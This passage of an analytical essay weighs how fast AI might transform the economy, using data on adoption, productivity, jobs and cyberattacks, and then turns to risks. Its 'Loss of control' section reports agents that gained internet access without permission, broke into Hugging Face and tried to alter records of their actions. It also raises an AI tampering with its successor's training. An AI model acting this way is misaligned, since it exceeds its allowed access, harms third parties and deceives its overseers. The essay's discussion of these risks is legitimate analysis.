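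Superhuman AI might also speed up its own adoption, but intelligence can remove some obstacles more easily than others. If a firm doesn't know how to use AI, better AI could largely solve that problem by learning the business and setting itself up, as a new employee would. Legal barriers and public distrust are harder to remove. AI can write an application for a new medicine in minutes and assemble the evidence for it, but an official still has to be willing to approve it. Other obstacles are physical. If doctors want to know whether a treatment prevents cancer from returning within five years, they have to wait five years or accept a less direct sign of success.

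Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI cut discovery to a week, the drug would still take about eight years, only a third less than before. But AI might find ten good candidates where researchers used to find one, and if hospitals could test them side by side, ten times as many new drugs would arrive eight years later. Slow testing therefore delays the benefits more than it limits them, and the first years after a breakthrough could look uneventful.

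Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because people would still have to run experiments, set up supplies of specialised materials and comply with regulations. This argument applies to inventions that need factories and approval, so it is less reassuring about anything an AI can do through a computer.

### How widely people and firms use AI

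Estimates of how many firms and workers use AI vary enormously:

- 24.6% of US businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to Census Bureau data for early October 2026 in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The figure was 17.3% in November 2025.
- Among US businesses with at least 250 employees, the share was 40.7%, as calculated by Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.
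- More than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).
- About 41% of US workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, and firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the labour force. TechInformed takes both figures from a Federal Reserve staff note.
- 69% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used AI, according to a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), *Firm Data on AI*.

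These figures can all be roughly right. Most businesses are tiny, so a count of businesses gives little weight to the large firms where many people work. A firm with thousands of employees can also count as an adopter because one department uses AI. Estimates already varied widely in mid-2024, when they ranged from about 5% to 40% for AI use at work in a review of 16 surveys that the Federal Reserve (2026) note refers to.

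Depth of use matters more for claim 5, and the surveys agree more closely on it. Two-thirds of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* used AI regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by at least half of the workers who perform them. AI has therefore spread quickly to most occupations without changing most of the work in them.

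### Output and productivity

Building data centres has had a clearer effect on the American economy than using AI has. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates this effect with the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy. He puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of the country's output. By the third quarter of 2026, spending above the earlier trend was 1.3% of output, but about one percentage point of that was imports, which don't add to American output. The construction boom had raised output by only about 0.3%. Higher share prices, which make people richer and more willing to spend, bring the total to 0.6%.

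Neither number measures how useful AI is. Building a data centre adds the same amount to output whether or not anyone later uses its chips. A rise in productivity, meaning output per hour of work, would be evidence of usefulness. Furman sees signs of such a rise but calls them "debatable and not large", and leaves them out of the calculation.

American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but AI probably isn't the main reason. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that most of the improvement began before generative AI had spread. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms used their existing capacity. In a July interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Furman guessed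 that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019.

Company executives report even less change from AI. In the four-country survey, nine in ten said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. The American executives surveyed in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) were more positive, but they perceived larger gains than the researchers could measure. METR's 2025 trial found that programmers also overestimated how much AI helped them.

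Furman forecasts that productivity growth will rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley expect. Output per hour would double in 28 years at 2.5% and in a little over seven at 10%. The lower rate would still be a great success by the standards of economic policy, but few people would say it changed everything.

The small effects so far are weaker evidence against claim 5 than they seem. They follow from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but an explosion inside a few companies would also barely show in national statistics until late. Furman also told Yicai that firms use only a small fraction of what existing models can do. He thinks most have not really started, some have become less productive while they learn, and perhaps a tenth have found large gains. If the rest copied that tenth, productivity could rise a good deal without any further progress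 in AI.

### Employment

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States, and the best recent studies disagree only about whether it has begun to hurt young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026. In occupations where AI can do much of the work, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in occupations less exposed to AI. The gap has widened steadily since they first measured it in August 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

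This gap opened mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed them. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where AI mainly assists workers. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms, which weakens the common explanation that those firms overhired during the pandemic. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller effect than the payroll data. The researchers therefore call the pattern an early indicator and don't claim that AI caused it.

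In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) did not find the same problem in unemployment figures. Recent American graduates were no more likely to be unemployed in the summer of 2026 than in earlier summers, and their position had not worsened significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result.

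Both studies could be right. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and becomes a sales assistant, employment is lower in an occupation exposed to AI, but unemployment does not rise. That would be a real loss for the graduate, but far from the end of work. Measures of underemployment, such as the share of graduates in jobs that don't need a degree, would help show whether this is happening.

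Employers' own reports are consistent with this. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their staff over six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change. Only about 18% of firms were using AI, so most of those reporting no change were not using it. If every change came from firms using AI, about a quarter of those firms had changed their staffing because of it, with increases and decreases almost equally common.

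### Cars and cyberattacks

Driverless cars illustrate how much the speed of AI adoption depends on who has to agree to it. In 2009, Google began the project that became the driverless-car company Waymo. In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune (November 2026). Even so, on 11 November California barred them from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. The cars still give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

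Kapoor and colleagues mention driverless cars as a case of resistance to a technology that is already safer than human drivers. But the freeway incidents show why regulators hesitate. A low average crash rate doesn't rule out a rare mistake that every car in the fleet would make in the same situation, and a mistake at freeway speed can kill. Companies also have to build each car and arrange depots, maps and permits in each city.

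Attackers on computer networks face none of this. They need no licence and can download a cheap model. They can also tolerate far more failure than a carmaker can, because an attack that works once in a hundred attempts may be very profitable. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to CyberScoop. Nippon.com reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The rate rose about eightfold, and many of the breaches probably involved AI.

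The British agency added that the attacks were not a new type and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Slow diffusion did not protect the victims, and their own slow adoption of known defences was part of the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that adoption takes time holds here too, but the delay favours the attacker.

Chan and colleagues expect that cyber defences might keep pace with threats, because AI can speed up both. In biology, by contrast, AI could help to design viruses and vaccines equally fast, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured, delivered and given to people one at a time. The general point is sound, but the line between digital and physical defence may be less clear than it looks, because software flaws have become easy to find but still need a busy person's attention to repair. In a ledger of flaws found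 by Anthropic's AI, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

### Medical and scientific gains

Slower progress would also bring most of the benefits that popular accounts expect from superintelligence, only later. Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion could bring forward benefits such as medical cures and manufacturing that assembles products atom by atom by years or decades. None of these needs a fast takeoff. AI is already producing important results in mathematics while improving gradually.

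A fast takeoff would help least with treatments that take many years to test, such as those for ageing. But getting a cure ten years sooner could save the life of someone who is seriously ill today, so speed matters to individuals even if humanity eventually gets the same cures either way.

### Mass unemployment

To replace most workers, AI would have to be broad, reliable and cheaper than people, but it would not have to be far more capable than them. A slow takeoff could therefore end in mass unemployment, possibly without any single year looking like a crisis. A fast takeoff would not necessarily cause it sooner, because employers would still have to adopt the new systems, and much physical work would need robots that factories had not yet built.

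The speed of change matters most for how well people could adapt. If an occupation shrinks by 3% a year, retirement and reduced hiring can absorb much of the loss, as seems to be happening with entry-level jobs now. If it shrinks by half in two years, employers would have to dismiss people in mid-career, and retraining would help little if AI was becoming able to do the new job at the same time. Executives in *Firm Data on AI* expect only a 0.7% cut in employment over three years, while their employees expect a 0.5% rise.

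Unemployment also may not follow even when AI can do a job. Demand can grow when a service gets cheaper, as happened with the reading of medical scans, and people may prefer a human nurse or teacher. These effects protect workers only as long as there are tasks that employers or customers would rather pay a person to do.

### Loss of control

AI systems that are not superintelligent have already acted outside their operators' limits. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board they had set up. They then gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done.

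OpenAI remained in control of its company, so the incident was a failure of containment and not a takeover. But it shows that a slow takeoff doesn't guarantee that developers will keep control of their AI. More capable agents might keep running on computers that their developer doesn't own, where switching them off would be much harder.

A fast takeoff would add dangers. As people do less of the research, they lose chances to notice problems and eventually the expertise to understand them. An AI with the wrong aims could also tamper with its successor's training. Companies now have months to study one model before the next depends on it. If a new generation arrived every week, they would have to rely on other AI systems to check it, and researchers do not yet know how to make such checks reliable. Chan and colleagues note that AI could also speed up safety research, but whether that is enough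 depends partly on whether companies give safety work a fair share of their chips.

### Concentration of power

A sudden concentration of power is the predicted harm that depends most on a fast takeoff. If one company or country were six months ahead of its nearest rival and AI progress became ten times as fast for both, that lead would amount to five years of progress at the present pace. Chan and colleagues fear that a state could use this to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, particularly in cyberspace, and that rivals who saw it coming might attack first. A government that merely expected a fast takeoff could start such a war, even if the takeoff would never have happened.

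AI could also make it easier to seize or keep power by a slower route. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, tax officials and police, who can refuse. If AI does their work, a government needs less of that cooperation. This could happen over decades with AI no better than a competent official. The rapid spread of AI makes the faster route harder, because a lead shrinks when rivals get similar systems. It does much less to prevent the slower one, since every government could automate its own police.

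### Extinction

Chan and colleagues treat human extinction as the extreme end of losing control of AI. It would require an AI, or people using one, to get past every remaining defence, which is much harder than causing a disaster. Most catastrophes leave survivors. A pandemic that killed nine in ten people would be the worst event in history, but hundreds of millions would still be alive. An argument that AI could cause extinction therefore usually needs an adversary that keeps acting after the first attack, or one that changes the planet so much that people can't live on it.

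Human extinction from AI does not strictly require a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI only slightly ahead of people could be enough, and a slow takeoff could also leave humanity too dependent on machines to resist them. A slower pace would mainly allow more time to notice smaller failures and respond to them. Extinction does not require wide commercial adoption either. AI's slow spread through hospitals and offices is the best evidence for gradual economic change, but it has almost no bearing on the chance that someone releases an engineered virus.

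### Utopia, extinction and what lies between

Popular accounts usually allow for only Urban's two endings, extinction and lasting safety, because they treat every other state as temporary. In these accounts, superintelligence would bring one of the two sooner, because it would be powerful enough either to destroy people or to protect them from every other danger.

This argument is about which permanent state humanity ends up in, and it gives little evidence of when. If the chance of entering one of the two states were 1% each year, humanity would have an even chance of still being in neither after 69 years. The claim that the change is quick therefore has to rest on the power of superintelligence, and so on claims 3 and 4.

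A lasting guarantee of survival also need not bring utopia. A dictatorship that used AI to prevent every revolt might keep humanity alive but miserable for a very long time. In the ending of *AI 2027* where people keep control, a small committee holds enormous power, which some readers would consider a success and others a catastrophe. Chan and colleagues also mention the marginalisation of humanity, in which people survive but no longer decide anything important.

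Many less extreme outcomes would mix benefits and harms. AI might cure several common cancers while making it much harder for young people to find a first job. It might make one country rich and leave its neighbours dependent on it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the harms of normal AI to resemble those of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality. The evidence so far best fits this middle ground. AI use has been shallow and its gains modest, while some young workers have fewer job openings and cyberattacks have risen. But this evidence comes from AI well short of superintelligence, so it can't rule out a more extreme outcome later.

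Expecting only paradise or extinction can also distort decisions. If those were the only possible outcomes, almost any sacrifice to change the odds would be worth making, and a problem such as unemployment would hardly matter. People who expect a range of outcomes have reason to work on several protections at once. Kapoor and colleagues favour this approach and think its most neglected part is resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover.

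### Signs that the lag is shortening

The most direct test would be to measure the lag between capability and adoption. For a task such as preparing a tax return or reviewing a contract, researchers could record when AI first did it reliably in realistic trials and when AI was doing half of all such work. If the gap shrank from ten years for the first few tasks to five and then two for later ones, electricity would be becoming a less useful precedent. The comparison should include tasks with legal or physical risks, because AI will probably take over easy office tasks first, which would make diffusion look faster than it is.

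Productivity growth would be the broadest sign of rapid change. A single good year means little, since productivity often jumps when firms make fuller use of existing staff and equipment. Several years of growth at 4% or 5%, after adjusting for that, would be well above what Furman expects, and would be stronger evidence if the industries that used AI most also improved most. An earlier sign might be a rise in the share of firms with big gains, which Furman roughly estimates at a tenth.

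In the labour market, rapid change would be suggested by the employment gap among young workers spreading to experienced ones, and by employers dismissing people instead of only hiring fewer. Rising output in the same occupations would be important additional evidence, because a recession could also reduce employment. For physical work, shorter clinical trials and faster approval of new factories would show that the longest delays had begun to shrink.

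Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments adjust policy on work in response to what they see in the labour market, but base safety measures on what AI can do. That division makes sense because the harms spread differently. A government can observe unemployment as it grows and still respond usefully, but an AI that could help to make a dangerous virus might contribute to an outbreak before economic statistics showed that it had this ability.

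Even simple counts of AI use are becoming harder to interpret. In November 2025, the Census Bureau switched from asking whether businesses used AI to produce goods or services to asking whether they used it in any part of the business, so earlier and later figures are not comparable. It changed the wording again on 19 October 2026 because of an executive order. Willison found that the survey now asks whether a business uses "Super Intelligence or SI", and that its examples include virtual agents for customer service. Randomly assigning firms to the old or new question would show how much of any further rise in reported use comes from the change of name.
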